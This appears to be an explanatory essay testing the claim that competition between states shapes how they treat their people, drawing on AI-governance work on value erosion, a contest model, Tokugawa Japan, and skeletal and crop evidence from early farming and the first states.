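# How competition between states and firms can worsen the treatment of people, from early farming to advanced AI

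## The claim and four questions for testing it

States compete for territory, wealth and security. They also shape how their people live, including how much of a harvest a farmer keeps, whether a worker may leave, and who is sent to school or to war. Historians and political scientists have long asked how far competition between states explains how they treat people. Over roughly the past decade, the question has also been taken up in AI governance, the study of the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It matters there because advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work states and firms now need people to do, could change what a government gains by looking after its population. Firms face similar pressure from their own rivals.

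The claim is that competition rewards whatever adds to a state's power, and that the technology of the time determines whether treating people well adds to it. Where factories run better with literate workers and armies fight better with healthy, willing soldiers, a government that cares only about power still has a reason to pay for schools and doctors. The same government may gain more by forcing farmers to stay on their land if its power depends on grain that officials can count and seize. This claim is more defensible than the simpler one that rivalry makes governments cruel, which doesn't fit the last two hundred years. In that time the great powers fought two world wars and built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, while people in the industrial countries came to live longer, eat better and choose their leaders.

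Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *AI Governance* (2022) that the good fortune of the industrial age may have depended on machinery making human labour more productive, so that national power came to rest on educated, free and supportive citizens. If so, nothing guarantees that the good fortune will last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blunter version of the claim from a paper by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." The words "whether or not" allow for competition that improves people's lives, so a case of improvement doesn't refute the claim.

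### How the idea reached AI governance

The argument began outside AI. In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do, Dafoe traced that shaping to military and economic competition. In the essay *AI Governance* (2020), he described "value erosion", the loss of something people value because it trades off against performance in a high-stakes contest. In February 2021, Garfinkel asked in *Is democracy a fad?* whether automation would undo the conditions that had let democracy spread. Dafoe's 2022 handbook chapter, which has the same main title as his 2020 essay, listed value erosion among the main risks from AI.

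"Anarchy as Architect" (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, *International Studies Quarterly*, December 2024) applied the argument to the internal structure of states. Kulveit and colleagues cited it in a January 2025 paper on how people might gradually lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) returned to Garfinkel's subject.

### Anarchy, competitive pressure and welfare

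In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules on them, rather than disorder, as in ordinary speech. Everyone's final recourse is therefore force, as Dafoe puts it in the 2022 chapter. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil after a 1994 agreement in which Russia, among others, promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later, and no court or police force could make it honour the agreement.

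Under such conditions, a state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours feel less safe, and they arm in turn. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, attributes this competition to the need for security rather than a desire for dominance. That is too generous as history, since many rulers have wanted dominance, so a test of the claim has to distinguish the two motives. The vocabulary of anarchy is also fairly recent. Donnelly (2015), in *The discourse of anarchy in IR*, examined 145 books, the earliest from 1895, and found that scholars rarely used anarchy as a central analytical concept before the 1980s. The tsars did not reason in these terms, but they could see that nobody would enforce a treaty on their behalf.

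All states share the condition of anarchy, but competitive pressure varies with how much a state or firm would lose, in resources, independence or even existence, by falling behind its rivals. Japan faced little of this pressure for about two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers, who shut out most foreigners and let gunmaking decline while the sea protected them. Then, as Dafoe recounted in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 with steamships, demonstrated their cannon and said he would come back with more. Within about fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and its successors were sending people abroad to learn Western industry.

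Competitive pressure can change a country even without a military threat. Britain once relied on local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought better suited to British ideas of democracy. According to Dafoe, it moved to a national grid when the extra cost of the local system became excessive. *Technological Change and the International System*, a 2021 journal article, proposes that, in general, stronger competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of new technology.

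Welfare here means people's health, length of life, consumption, safety and freedom. Pensions, unemployment pay and similar benefits are called "social spending", which may or may not raise welfare. The parts of welfare can move in opposite directions, so income alone can't show whether people's lives improved. In the United States, income per head rose in the decades before the Civil War, but surviving records suggest that men who grew up then were shorter as adults than their fathers' generation, a sign of worse food or more disease in childhood.

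### Measuring how people lived

Dafoe said in the same interview that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell during the long period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Most of these people left no written account of their lives, so researchers infer their condition from five main kinds of evidence, each with a characteristic fault.

Skeletons provide the oldest evidence. Illness or hunger that stops a child's growth can leave a permanent line in the tooth enamel, anaemia may leave pits in the skull, and bones also preserve healed fractures and signs of some infections. These marks form only if a person survives long enough, so someone who dies quickly of an infection leaves bones with no sign of it. A cemetery full of skeletons with lesions may therefore hold a sicker population or a hardier one, an ambiguity that anthropologists call the osteological paradox.

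Adult height reflects how much nourishment a child had left for growth after meeting the demands of illness and work. Genes account for much of the difference in height between individuals, but a population's genes change slowly, so a drop in average height over a generation or two points to living conditions. For recent centuries, the figures come mostly from army and prison registers, which may not represent the whole population. When civilian jobs pay well, tall and well-fed men have less reason to enlist, so the average height of recruits can fall even if the average for all men does not. Some economic historians suspect that this explains part of the American decline in height.

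Death rates are the most direct measure, but they can be misread. A life expectancy at birth of thirty mostly reflects how many infants died, not that adults typically died at thirty. Death records are also least reliable in the famines and wars that matter most to the claim, because clerks stop recording deaths or governments hide them. Demographers then have to estimate the deaths by comparing one census with the next, and their totals for a single famine can differ by millions.

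Real wages are money wages divided by the price of a fixed basket of food, fuel, cloth and rent, so they measure what a day's work would buy. For some European towns, the series go back to the Middle Ages. They cover wage-earners, often building labourers. A serf who owed a lord three days' labour a week received no wage for it, so a wage series can leave out most of the population in a society of serfs.

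The last measure is legal freedom, meaning whether people may move, marry, own property, change employer or take a superior to court. Changes in legal freedom are the easiest to date because laws have dates. But a statute records what a government wanted, not necessarily what happened. Peasants ran away from estates they were legally forbidden to leave, and landlords held people who were legally free.

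We have no common scale for comparing a centimetre of height with the right to leave the village. Conclusions are safest when several measures with unrelated faults agree.

### The questions

Each historical case in the chapters that follow has to face the same four questions.

1. Did decision-makers act because of a rival?
2. Did harsher treatment add to power?
3. Did welfare measurably fall?
4. Could a gentler policy have kept up?

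Private papers are better evidence of motive than speeches. Dafoe observes that the fear of losing ground to an adversary can be a powerful motive for domestic reform in almost any country. Politicians know this, so they have a reason to invoke an adversary whether or not they are worried about one. Timing is also useful evidence, because a policy that follows a defeat and lapses when the threat recedes looks like a response to the threat. But rulers also want revenue for domestic reasons, such as holding off their own nobles, and would press their subjects hard for it even without foreign rivals.

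A lack of archival evidence that competition influenced a decision doesn't show that it had no effect. Wars are rare in any given year, as Dafoe points out, and much of the effect of competition works through people who have absorbed the threat and plan around it without saying so. For the first farmers, we have no record of any decision-makers, so a useful substitute is to check whether communities that farmed displaced or absorbed those that did not, since a practice can spread that way without anybody intending it.

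The question about power guards against a circular argument. If treatment improved, a defender of the claim can always say that technology must have favoured good treatment, and if it worsened, that technology must have favoured bad. The claim would then fit any outcome and so predict nothing. To avoid this, one has to establish how harsh treatment affected revenue, output or military strength using evidence other than whether treatment improved or worsened. Harsh treatment may have had no effect on them, or may even have reduced them, for example because dead peasants pay no tax or because frightened engineers hide their mistakes.

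A fall in welfare has to be measured against a baseline. Consumption drops in almost any country at war, including those that treat their people comparatively well, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count the effects of war as effects of policy. Where records allow, comparisons with the country's earlier trend or with a neighbour that faced similar shocks are more informative.

The hardest of the four questions is whether a gentler policy would have worked, because it concerns events that never happened. Three kinds of evidence can help answer it: states that met a comparable threat by milder means, proposals that officials considered and rejected at the time, and economic models that estimate the effects of another policy. None is conclusive. A policy that looks unnecessary in hindsight may have looked like the only safe choice to people who did not know when the next war would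 come.

Considering motive and alternatives together separates a real cause from a pretext. If a ruler would have bound the peasants to the land anyway to please the landlords, the foreign enemy is a pretext, even if the enemy was real and the army did gain. If the ruler truly feared the enemy but a milder policy would have produced just as strong an army, rivalry explains why the state wanted the army, but something else explains the cruelty, perhaps ideology or pressure from the landlords. Competition forced the harm only if the fear was genuine and no gentler policy would have kept up with the rival. In an intermediate case, leaders wrongly believe that only harsh measures will save them. Competition then causes the harm through that belief but does not require it.

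Which remedy might help depends on whether competition really forces rivals to treat people badly or only gives them an excuse. In the first case, a rule that binds all the rivals at once should let each of them treat people less harshly. In the second, the rule would remove the excuse but not the policy's actual motive.

In notes for an appearance before Congress, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared to argue that breaking up his company would undermine a "key asset for America" and "strengthen Chinese companies". Dafoe cites the notes in the 2022 chapter as an example of value erosion, because competitive markets are among the values he thinks global competition may be eroding. The notes could equally illustrate a pretext. Facebook would have had strong reasons to resist a break-up even without Chinese competitors, so competition with China does little to explain its position.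 Whether several smaller American firms could have competed successfully with Chinese ones is a separate factual question, and Zuckerberg's argument isn't false just because it served his interests.

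## How competition between states selects for or against welfare

Competition between states changes how people live in many countries only when a stronger way of organising a state spreads beyond the state that found it. Political scientists call this process "selection", a term borrowed from biology, although a state, unlike an animal, can study a rival and change during its own lifetime.

### How a practice spreads

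Gunpowder weapons made war more expensive in Europe. Cannon could break the high walls that had protected towns and independent lords, so rulers built low, thick fortifications, which only large armies could besiege. Rulers needed money for these walls and armies often, since Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, count 34 European wars in the sixteenth century, or a new one about every three years. In their model, rulers of countries that were already fairly united built up central taxation, because extra revenue now helped them win wars. Where regions and nobles could block central taxes, rulers did better to stop competing, and their countries fell further behind.

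A state that fell behind its rivals could cease to exist. Poland's nobles kept their king short of money and soldiers, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves.

Practices also spread by copying, without conquest. Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1870–71 with conscripts and a professional general staff, a body of officers who planned wars in peacetime. Japan set up a general staff in 1878 and the United States in 1903, though neither had lost a war to Prussia. Some leaders act before anyone has been beaten. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching each one crash. He calls this "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aviation.

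Victors can impose their institutions too, as the United States did in Japan and western Germany after 1945 and the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe. This complicates the theory, because imposed institutions spread whether or not they added to the winner's strength. States across a whole region may come to treat their people well or badly because of who won a war, even if the winner's treatment of its own people did not help it win.

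Most of this argument goes back to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which compared states under anarchy to firms in a market. Firms that come closer to maximising profit tend to survive, even if their owners don't care about doing so, and other firms imitate them. Waltz expected states to grow alike for the same reason. But he was writing about how states behave towards one another, and he left most of what happens inside them to other theories.

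Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, asks why territorial states, with one ruler and fixed borders, prevailed over other forms of organisation, such as the leagues of trading cities in northern Europe. Part of his answer is that territorial rulers standardised weights and measures, and a better-ordered economy could support a bigger war. He also argues that rulers preferred to deal with counterparts who could make commitments for everyone inside a known border. A form of government could therefore lose ground because other governments wouldn't make agreements with it, as well as by losing battles.

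Dafoe's own contribution is to explain how people can be free to choose in the short run yet have little choice in the long run. He describes layers of selection. Anyone with an idea for a new kind of art can make some, but spreading it everywhere takes money and requires that other groups not oppose it too strongly. A way of living also needs resources to last and spread, which brings it into economic competition, and sooner or later a neighbour may try to take those resources by force. In his thesis, Dafoe placed the natural environment above both economic and military competition, since a society that wins its wars can still exhaust its soil. He responds to the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

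### Where welfare comes in

Competition between states favors treating ordinary people well or badly only if that treatment makes a state stronger or weaker.

Dafoe developed the idea of value erosion by generalising from a narrower worry about safety, that a developer racing to build advanced AI may skip tests that slow it down. In the 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe extends that worry to other things people value, such as privacy, equality, environmental sustainability and technological development that isn't concentrated in a few places. Each competitor that gives something up makes it harder for the others to keep it, so the losses spread even if none of them wants the result.

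Dafoe thinks that, over a long enough period, this could fill the world with countries, organisations or autonomous AI systems whose values nobody would have chosen, and fix those values in place. He credits several earlier versions of the idea, including a 2004 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the future of human evolution and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy that has lost most things not adapted to market competition. Dafoe is unsure whether the slowness of the process helps, because it gives people time to notice the loss and agree on limits but may also mean they are never alarmed enough to act.

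Competition between states does not threaten everything people value. Vaccinating soldiers protects them and makes the army stronger, so competition gives a government no reason to stop.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, "Anarchy as Architect: Competitive Pressure, Technology, and the Internal Structure of States" argues more broadly that competitive pressures on states strongly influence how far those states support human flourishing. Technology can reverse the direction of that influence. If new machines make workers more valuable, a state that neglects its workers falls behind. That penalty shrinks if the machines do the workers' jobs instead.

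An essay from RAND, an American research organisation, applies similar reasoning to the rivalry between the United States and China. It argues that nations fall behind partly because their institutions and social contract no longer suit the competition of the day, even where they could have kept up in technology or industrial output. If that is right, rivalry can push governments to repair the social contract. People won't necessarily fare well under the repaired contract, because the competition rewards dynamism and adaptation, which can come with long hours and little security.

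### Japan and the limits of opting out

Dafoe used Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns as a case of a community deliberately rejecting a useful military technology, to see how long that decision lasted.

Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the civil wars of the late sixteenth century. The new shogunate then restricted production, demand from armies largely ended, and gun design changed little for two centuries while European weapons improved. Dafoe says the regime gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns until the country had forgotten how. The claim about forgetting is overstated, since lords kept matchlocks in their arsenals throughout the period and farmers used guns to drive boar and deer off their crops. This doesn't undermine Dafoe's argument, which requires only that Japan fell far behind and suffered no consequences for a long time.

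The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that the sea gave Japan a freedom to restrict guns that a country on the Asian steppes would not have had. The shoguns also had a domestic reason to keep guns scarce. They had won a civil war and their most likely enemies were other Japanese lords, so scarcity helped them hold on to power. The policy seems more like a response to rivals at home than an example of a society rising above competition.

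Japan faced foreign pressure before Commodore Perry's American squadron arrived in 1853. News of Britain's victory over China in the first Opium War alarmed Japanese officials, and in 1842 the shogunate withdrew its standing order to fire on foreign ships. By the early 1850s one southern domain, Saga, was casting iron cannon using instructions from a Dutch book. Perry's steamships made the threat more urgent. Under treaties signed in 1858, Japan kept its government but lost control of its tariffs and the right to try most foreigners in its own courts.

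The leaders who took power in Japan in 1868 were under military pressure from foreign powers. They abolished the domains and the samurai's privileges, and gave commoners the right to move and to choose an occupation. They also required commoners to send sons to a conscript army and to pay land tax in cash, even in bad years, and some commoners rioted against both. Japan later became a military threat to its own neighbours, defeating Russia in 1905 and annexing Korea in 1910.

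The evidence about motive in Japan's case is about as strong as such evidence can be. But Dafoe admits that he picked Japan for its clarity and that most cases are less clear, partly because people also copy countries they admire. Japan shows that selection can work this way, but not how often it does.

### What a contest costs

Economists have a simple model of why both sides in a rivalry can lose even when neither makes a mistake. Two states compete for a prize worth V, such as a province or control of a trade route. One spends x on the contest and the other spends y, and neither gets its spending back. The first state wins with probability x/(x+y), so if it spends twice as much as its rival, it wins two times in three.

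If two states spend x and y competing for a prize worth V, the first state's expected gain is V·x/(x+y) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected prize, which happens when V·y/(x+y)² = 1. The same condition applies to the other state with x and y exchanged, so each spends V/4. If the prize is worth 100, each state spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, and together they spend half the prize.

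Both sides would be better off spending 1 each, since each would still have an even chance of winning and would expect to gain 49. But this bargain is unstable, because if one side spends 1, the other does best by spending 9, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of winning and an expected gain of 81. The first side would then do best by spending 21, and the other would do best by responding with just under 25. Total spending rises with the number of rivals, and the same calculation gives 80 for five equal competitors and 90 for ten.

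Dafoe finds some comfort in the result that two players lose half the prize, because it means rational rivals stop well short of spending everything. He also uses a related model in which rivals bid with risk instead of money. In that model, a leader who thought winning would improve on the present as much as nuclear war would worsen it would accept up to a 33 per cent chance of such a war. Dafoe lists reasons to expect worse in practice. Leaders may be new to the game, overconfident, or eager to win for its own sake. If they can't observe how much risk the other side is taking, each may assume that the other is the reckless one.

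The model explains why rivalry is expensive, but not how a state treats its people, because the "spending" in it could be on either weapons or health care. To explain that treatment, we need to know how spending on people affects a state's power.

### How much a state would spend on people for the sake of power

The next formula is a made-up illustration, not a published model or an estimate of anything. Let h be the share of a state's resources that goes to its people, in food, health, schooling and so on. The remainder, 1−h, goes to weapons, factories and the like. Let a, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much the people's condition matters to power under the technology of the time. Then:

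power = h^a × (1−h)^(1−a)

A ruler who cares only about power should set h, the share of the state's resources spent on its people, equal to a. (Taking logarithms gives a·ln h + (1−a)·ln(1−h), which is greatest where a/h = (1−a)/(1−h), so h = a.) So a is also the power-maximising welfare share. Such a ruler would spend 30 per cent of the state's resources on its people if a = 0.3, but only 5 per cent if a = 0.05.

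Suppose a different government wants to spend half of everything on its people because it thinks they deserve it. How much it loses by doing so depends heavily on a.

| How much people's condition matters (a) | Share that maximises power | Power lost by spending half on people | Largest share that costs no more than 10% of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | none | 72% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 8% | 53% |
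| 0.05 | 5% | 39% | 21% |

A state with 8 per cent less power than it could have had will often survive, but one with 39 per cent less may not if it has a strong and hostile neighbour. A lower value of a therefore hurts people in two ways. A selfish ruler offers them less, and a generous ruler loses much more power by being generous. Neglecting people also reduces a ruler's power. When a is 0.5, a ruler who spends only 10 per cent on people has 40 per cent less power than one who spends half.

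The last column measures slack, which is how far a state can depart from the most competitive policy without rivals punishing it. A state that can safely lose a tenth of its power may go well beyond the power-maximising share, but how far again depends on the value of a.

The formula assumes a fixed budget, but schooling and health can make the whole economy grow, and people may live better on a small share of a large economy than on a large share of a poor one (5 per cent of 1,000 is more than 30 per cent of 100). It treats everyone alike, though a state might need healthy engineers and have no use for its pensioners. It omits freedom, which a ruler can take away without spending much, and revolt, which gives even a ruler without foreign rivals a reason to keep people fed. It also gives only one best policy for each value of a, whereas real states may have several ways of being equally strong.

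Whether advanced AI would lower a, and by how much, is an open question that the formula can't settle.

### Two centuries of technology adoption

Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad tested the first half of the theory, that competition makes states adopt new technology, in *Technological Change and the International System*. They set out to explain why adoption comes in waves, with many countries taking up many technologies faster at the same time. The features of individual countries can't easily explain this worldwide pattern.

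Milner and Solstad argue that how quickly countries adopt new technology depends on how power is distributed among states. In a concentrated international system, where a few states hold most of the power, the others have less to gain from competing. Every government has more reason to fear attack or coercion when power is more evenly spread. Using two hundred years of data, Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted new technologies faster when the system was less concentrated. They also found that changes in concentration had a "temporally causal" effect on adoption, which rules out the simplest objection, that new technology spread power among states rather than the spread of power speeding adoption. Government policies to promote adoption were related to worries about growing competition, which is some evidence that competition affects adoption through leaders' decisions.

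This is the best statistical support the theory has. But there was only one international system over those two centuries, and it shifted between concentrated and dispersed only a few times, so it is hard to rule out the effects of other changes in the same decades. More importantly, the outcome measured is technology, not welfare, so the evidence supports only part of the theory. A government that adopts railways faster because it fears its neighbours may use them to carry grain into a famine district or out of one.

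### How much pressure is left

States now rarely cease to exist, and few governments have tried to annex an entire recognised state since 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove Iraqi forces out within seven months. Selection, in the sense of weak states disappearing, seems to have mostly stopped.

Waltz knew that states die much less often than firms, but he didn't think this damaged his theory, because surviving states still imitate successful ones. A state can also lose a great deal without disappearing. *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) models the bargains weaker governments strike with an imperial centre, from paying tribute to accepting rule as one of its departments. Japan's treaties of 1858 fall somewhere in that range. Leaders who fear such a bargain have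 enough reason to reform.

When states copy successful rivals, the effects of competition depend more on what leaders believe. Conquest removes weak states even if nobody understands why they were weak, but imitators have to guess which part of the winner's system mattered. When Japan beat Russia in 1905, many reformers in Persia and China concluded that Japan's constitution had made the difference, since the tsar ruled without one. They may well have been wrong about why Japan won, but their belief helped bring Persia a parliament the next year, which gave some people more say in how they were governed.

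Selection is also slow. Japan lagged for two centuries before anyone forced it to change, and a technology can emerge and become obsolete in less time. Many states therefore have institutions suited to an earlier age. States can adapt much faster when their leaders anticipate the pressure, as Japan's new leaders did when they introduced schooling, conscription and a new tax system within about five years. Still, the theory is better at predicting the direction of change over several decades than what a government will do next year.

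Safety from invasion should also give a state some slack in military competition. Wiblin asks Dafoe whether Britain, with nuclear weapons and mostly friendly neighbours, really chooses its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era but maintains that it still operates. The Soviet case supports both of them. By the 1970s the Soviet Union's nuclear arsenal made an invasion close to unthinkable, yet it kept putting a large part of its output into arms because its leaders compared themselves with the United States in much more than the ability to deter an attack.

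Whether slack helps people depends on who governs them, because it frees a government to follow its own preferences, and those may be terrible. North Korea's weapons make outside attack less likely, and its rulers have used that security to keep a system that impoverishes most of the population.

### Rulers, subjects and choice

A deeper objection is that rulers take what they can from their subjects with or without foreign rivals. The Tokugawa lords commonly claimed 40 to 50 percent of the assessed rice crop during two centuries with no foreign war. In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2023) argue that the kind of state that emerges depends on a contest between elites and society. Elites strengthen the state because a strong state is productive and helps them control society. Society can respond by building its own ability to act together.

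An earlier draft, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2017), observes that societies with similar geography, economies and outside influences have developed very different states. Eighteenth-century Britain and Prussia both survived repeated wars against strong enemies. Britain borrowed on the credit of a parliament, while Prussia had the help of nobles who held much of the peasantry in serfdom. Foreign pressure alone can't explain that difference, so the two cases are a serious problem for any version of the theory in which competition leaves only one way to organise a state.

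Defenders of the theory can, however, cite one finding from the same draft. In its model, the most capable states are those in which state and society keep competing, not those in which the state dominates. Gennaioli and Voth reach a compatible conclusion for a different reason. They argue that limits on a ruler's power reduce domestic opposition to central government, so a ruler who is building a state to fight wars has more reason to accept such limits. If both are right, rivalry between states sometimes gives subjects more power. It still matters who holds power at home when the foreign threat arrives, because the same threat may lead one king to call a parliament and another to make a deal with the landlords.

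The remaining critics think the theory understates people's influence over technology. Social constructivists, who study how people shape technology through their decisions and beliefs, examine particular inventions and find arguments, dead ends and designs that could have turned out differently. Dafoe began his doctorate in a department known for this approach, where he was told that nobody serious believed in technological determinism. He came to think that the disagreement was mostly about scale. In his analogy, scientists who explain waves by wind or by thrown rocks dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the water rises with the Moon, because the colleague can't explain why. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the explanation that technological determinism has lacked.

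Constructivists also worry that officials who say they had no choice are excusing themselves. Dafoe answers that reformers who overestimate their freedom will waste effort where the system resists change. But he isn't a strict determinist. In the same interview, he says a great deal can depend on the ideas and character of the few people present at a decisive moment, which is partly why he joined an AI company. Japan in the 1860s fits both views. Factions fought over what the country should become, and different winners might have built something quite different, but Japan could no longer realistically leave its coast as it was.

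The constructivist argument that is hardest to answer is that anarchy doesn't make every neighbour an enemy. Canada has no court to protect it from the United States, yet it doesn't plan its schools or hospitals around the danger of an American invasion. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but now share a currency and leave their border almost unguarded. Their governments and voters reduced what each country could hope to gain by defeating the other. In the contest model, this lowers V, and each side spends less as a result.

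## Farming: stronger societies and less healthy people

People lived by hunting, fishing and gathering until about 12,000 years ago, when communities in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from Iraq to the eastern Mediterranean, began planting cereals and keeping animals. According to *Spread of the cycles*, farming began independently at least six to ten times and spread to many, but not all, cultures. Farmers came to outnumber foragers almost everywhere, yet in many places they seem to have been shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. Farming may therefore be the earliest practice that spread through competition while making the typical person worse off.

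### More work for the same food

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that farming returned about 63 per cent as much food energy per hour of work as foraging (1,041 kilocalories against 1,662). He used records of recent foragers and of recent farmers who worked by hand, and he counted the time spent husking and grinding grain as well as the time in the fields. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for farming, that it was an easier way to get food.

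The foragers' returns varied widely and came from few groups, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But most of the known faults in the data favour the farmers. Recent farmers have metal tools and grains that their ancestors improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers didn't want. Farming was also riskier, because a village that depends on two crops can run short of food for a year, with nobody able to share, while a forager who eats many species may run short for only a week.

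A family could still gain by planting a little, because it would give up only its least productive foraging. Bowles thinks this explains how farming began but not how it replaced foraging, since the last wild foods a family gives up are those that yield the most for the effort. Foragers also tended to share food as soon as they got it, so a family that weeded a field for months might see its neighbours eat the harvest. The change was slow, and the domestication of rice in China may have taken as long as five thousand years.

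### How a worse life could spread

Farming produced more food per hectare. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that extra food leaves a larger population but doesn't make people better off for long. When food is plentiful, more children survive and have children themselves. More people then share the same land, and food per person falls until births only just replace deaths.

The numbers below are invented. Two groups hold equal areas of land, and one person in five can fight. A ration keeps one adult well fed for a year.

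| | Foragers | Farmers at first | Farmers after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rations produced a year | 110 | 130 | 900 |
| Rations per person | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Fighters | 20 | 20 | 200 |

The first farmers eat better than the foragers because they work longer hours. After some generations, their descendants still work longer than the foragers but eat worse, and they have ten times as many fighters. Even if each forager fought as well as three farmers, the farmers would have the stronger force.

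The farming population would have grown even without rivals, but rivalry makes it dangerous to limit that growth. A farming group that kept its births low could go on eating 1.3 rations per person, but it would have only 20 fighters and might have a neighbour with 200. This is an example of what Dafoe calls value erosion.

In the example, the farmers' population stops growing at a lower level of food than the foragers' did. Bowles suggests that one reason is that mothers who stay in one place can raise children more easily and have more of them. He also reports the idea that stored grain and livestock attracted raiders, so farmers armed themselves and then took over their neighbours' land with their weapons and greater numbers. Disease complicates this account because it kills people and leaves more food for the survivors, so early farmers could have been reasonably well fed and still ill.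 Bowles made a similar point in New Scientist (2011), writing that their poor health may have come from living close to one another and to their animals.

### The skeletal evidence

Earlier studies estimated that the first farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 centimetres shorter than the foragers who preceded them. In Europe, though, many of the farmers were migrants. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimates from ancient DNA that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Some of the fall in height may therefore be due to ancestry rather than living conditions.

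*An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate genetic from other influences on height. It used bones and DNA from the same 167 people, who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago, to compare each person's estimated height with a genetic score for how tall they would tend to be. Relative to these scores, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.82 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers and 2.21 centimetres shorter than people of the later Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. If there were no real difference between the periods, chance would produce gaps at least this large about four and seven times in a hundred, respectively.

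These results are fragile. The genetic score explains only about 8 per cent of the variation in height, so it may miss much of the inherited difference. When Marciniak and colleagues added a broader measure of ancestry, the gap with the foragers shrank to 2.82 centimetres (p = 0.12) and the gap with later periods to 0.38 centimetres. They think this adjustment overcorrects, because the two genetic measures overlap. The sample also includes only 23 people from before farming, out of 167, and they are spread over some thirty thousand years. In an earlier study with height estimates for 1,159 people, Cox and colleagues found similar average heights just before and just after farming reached Europe.

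Other evidence mostly agrees with Marciniak's main result. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adult skeletons from central and southeast Europe and described impaired growth followed by six thousand years of gradual recovery, with variation between regions. A review passage in *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that, worldwide, most studies find a decline in height, while a few find no change or a small rise. It attributes the decline to narrower diets, famine and the infections that came with settled life.

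Marks of childhood illness are less helpful. Marciniak and colleagues found at least one mark on 14 of the 18 Neolithic skeletons that were complete enough to check, but also on 12 of the 13 from the Bronze Age, when average height had recovered. Only five of the skeletons they could check fully came from before farming, too few for a comparison. Relative to their expected heights, people with marks were less than a centimetre shorter than people without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

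The osteological paradox applies to height as well as to these marks. If more sickly children survived in settled families than among foragers, farmers' cemeteries would hold more short adults with damaged teeth, even though farming had improved children's chances of survival. Farmers might also have been smaller because they had larger families. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that smaller bodies coincided with population growth in the central Mediterranean, and proposes that people's energy went into having children or fighting infection, leaving less for growth.

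It still seems more likely than not that childhood health declined modestly among the early farmers of Europe. It is much less certain that they also lived shorter lives.

### Grain, taxes and forced labour

Villages farmed for thousands of years before anyone ruled them from a distance. Uruk, often considered the first state, arose in southern Iraq a little over five thousand years ago. The usual explanation for states is that better harvests left a surplus that could feed kings, priests and soldiers. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, object that better harvests would have led to population growth, leaving no surplus.

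Mayshar and colleagues argue that the type of crop mattered more. Wheat and barley ripen above ground, and farmers have to harvest them within a short season and store them for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Grain also keeps well and provides a lot of energy for its weight, so it can feed a distant palace. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground until somebody wants it, and it rots soon after harvest. They quote the political scientist James Scott, who wrote, "History records no cassava states". The Incas ruled potato growers, but people in the Andes freeze-dried their potatoes, which made them about as easy to store as grain.

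On this account, a ruler can tax farmers who have nothing to spare. Some starve or raise fewer children, and the population shrinks. Each remaining farmer then has more land and a bigger harvest, until the smaller village can feed itself and the tax collector from a surplus that the tax itself created. In the long run the survivors may eat no worse than their grandparents did, so a study of their bones could miss the harm to the people who went hungry in between.

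To test the idea, Mayshar and colleagues used records of 1,248 pre-industrial societies, in which political authority above the village is ranked on a five-step scale from none to a large state. Rulers may push their subjects into growing grain, so besides looking at what people actually grew, the team used climate data to estimate how many more calories cereals could yield than roots in each place. Depending on cereals raised a society by more than one step, enough to turn a large chiefdom into a state, while the general productivity of the land had no detectable effect. Cereal growers also paid heavier taxes, though that result comes from only 56 societies.

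Most of those records date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the first states, so the team also looked at what happened when crops crossed the Atlantic after 1492. Political hierarchy grew where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over roots, and again the productivity of the land itself didn't matter. The team accepts that taxation may not be the whole explanation. Large granaries might have needed somebody to run them, and because grain is easy to transport, it might have encouraged trade, which needs laws.

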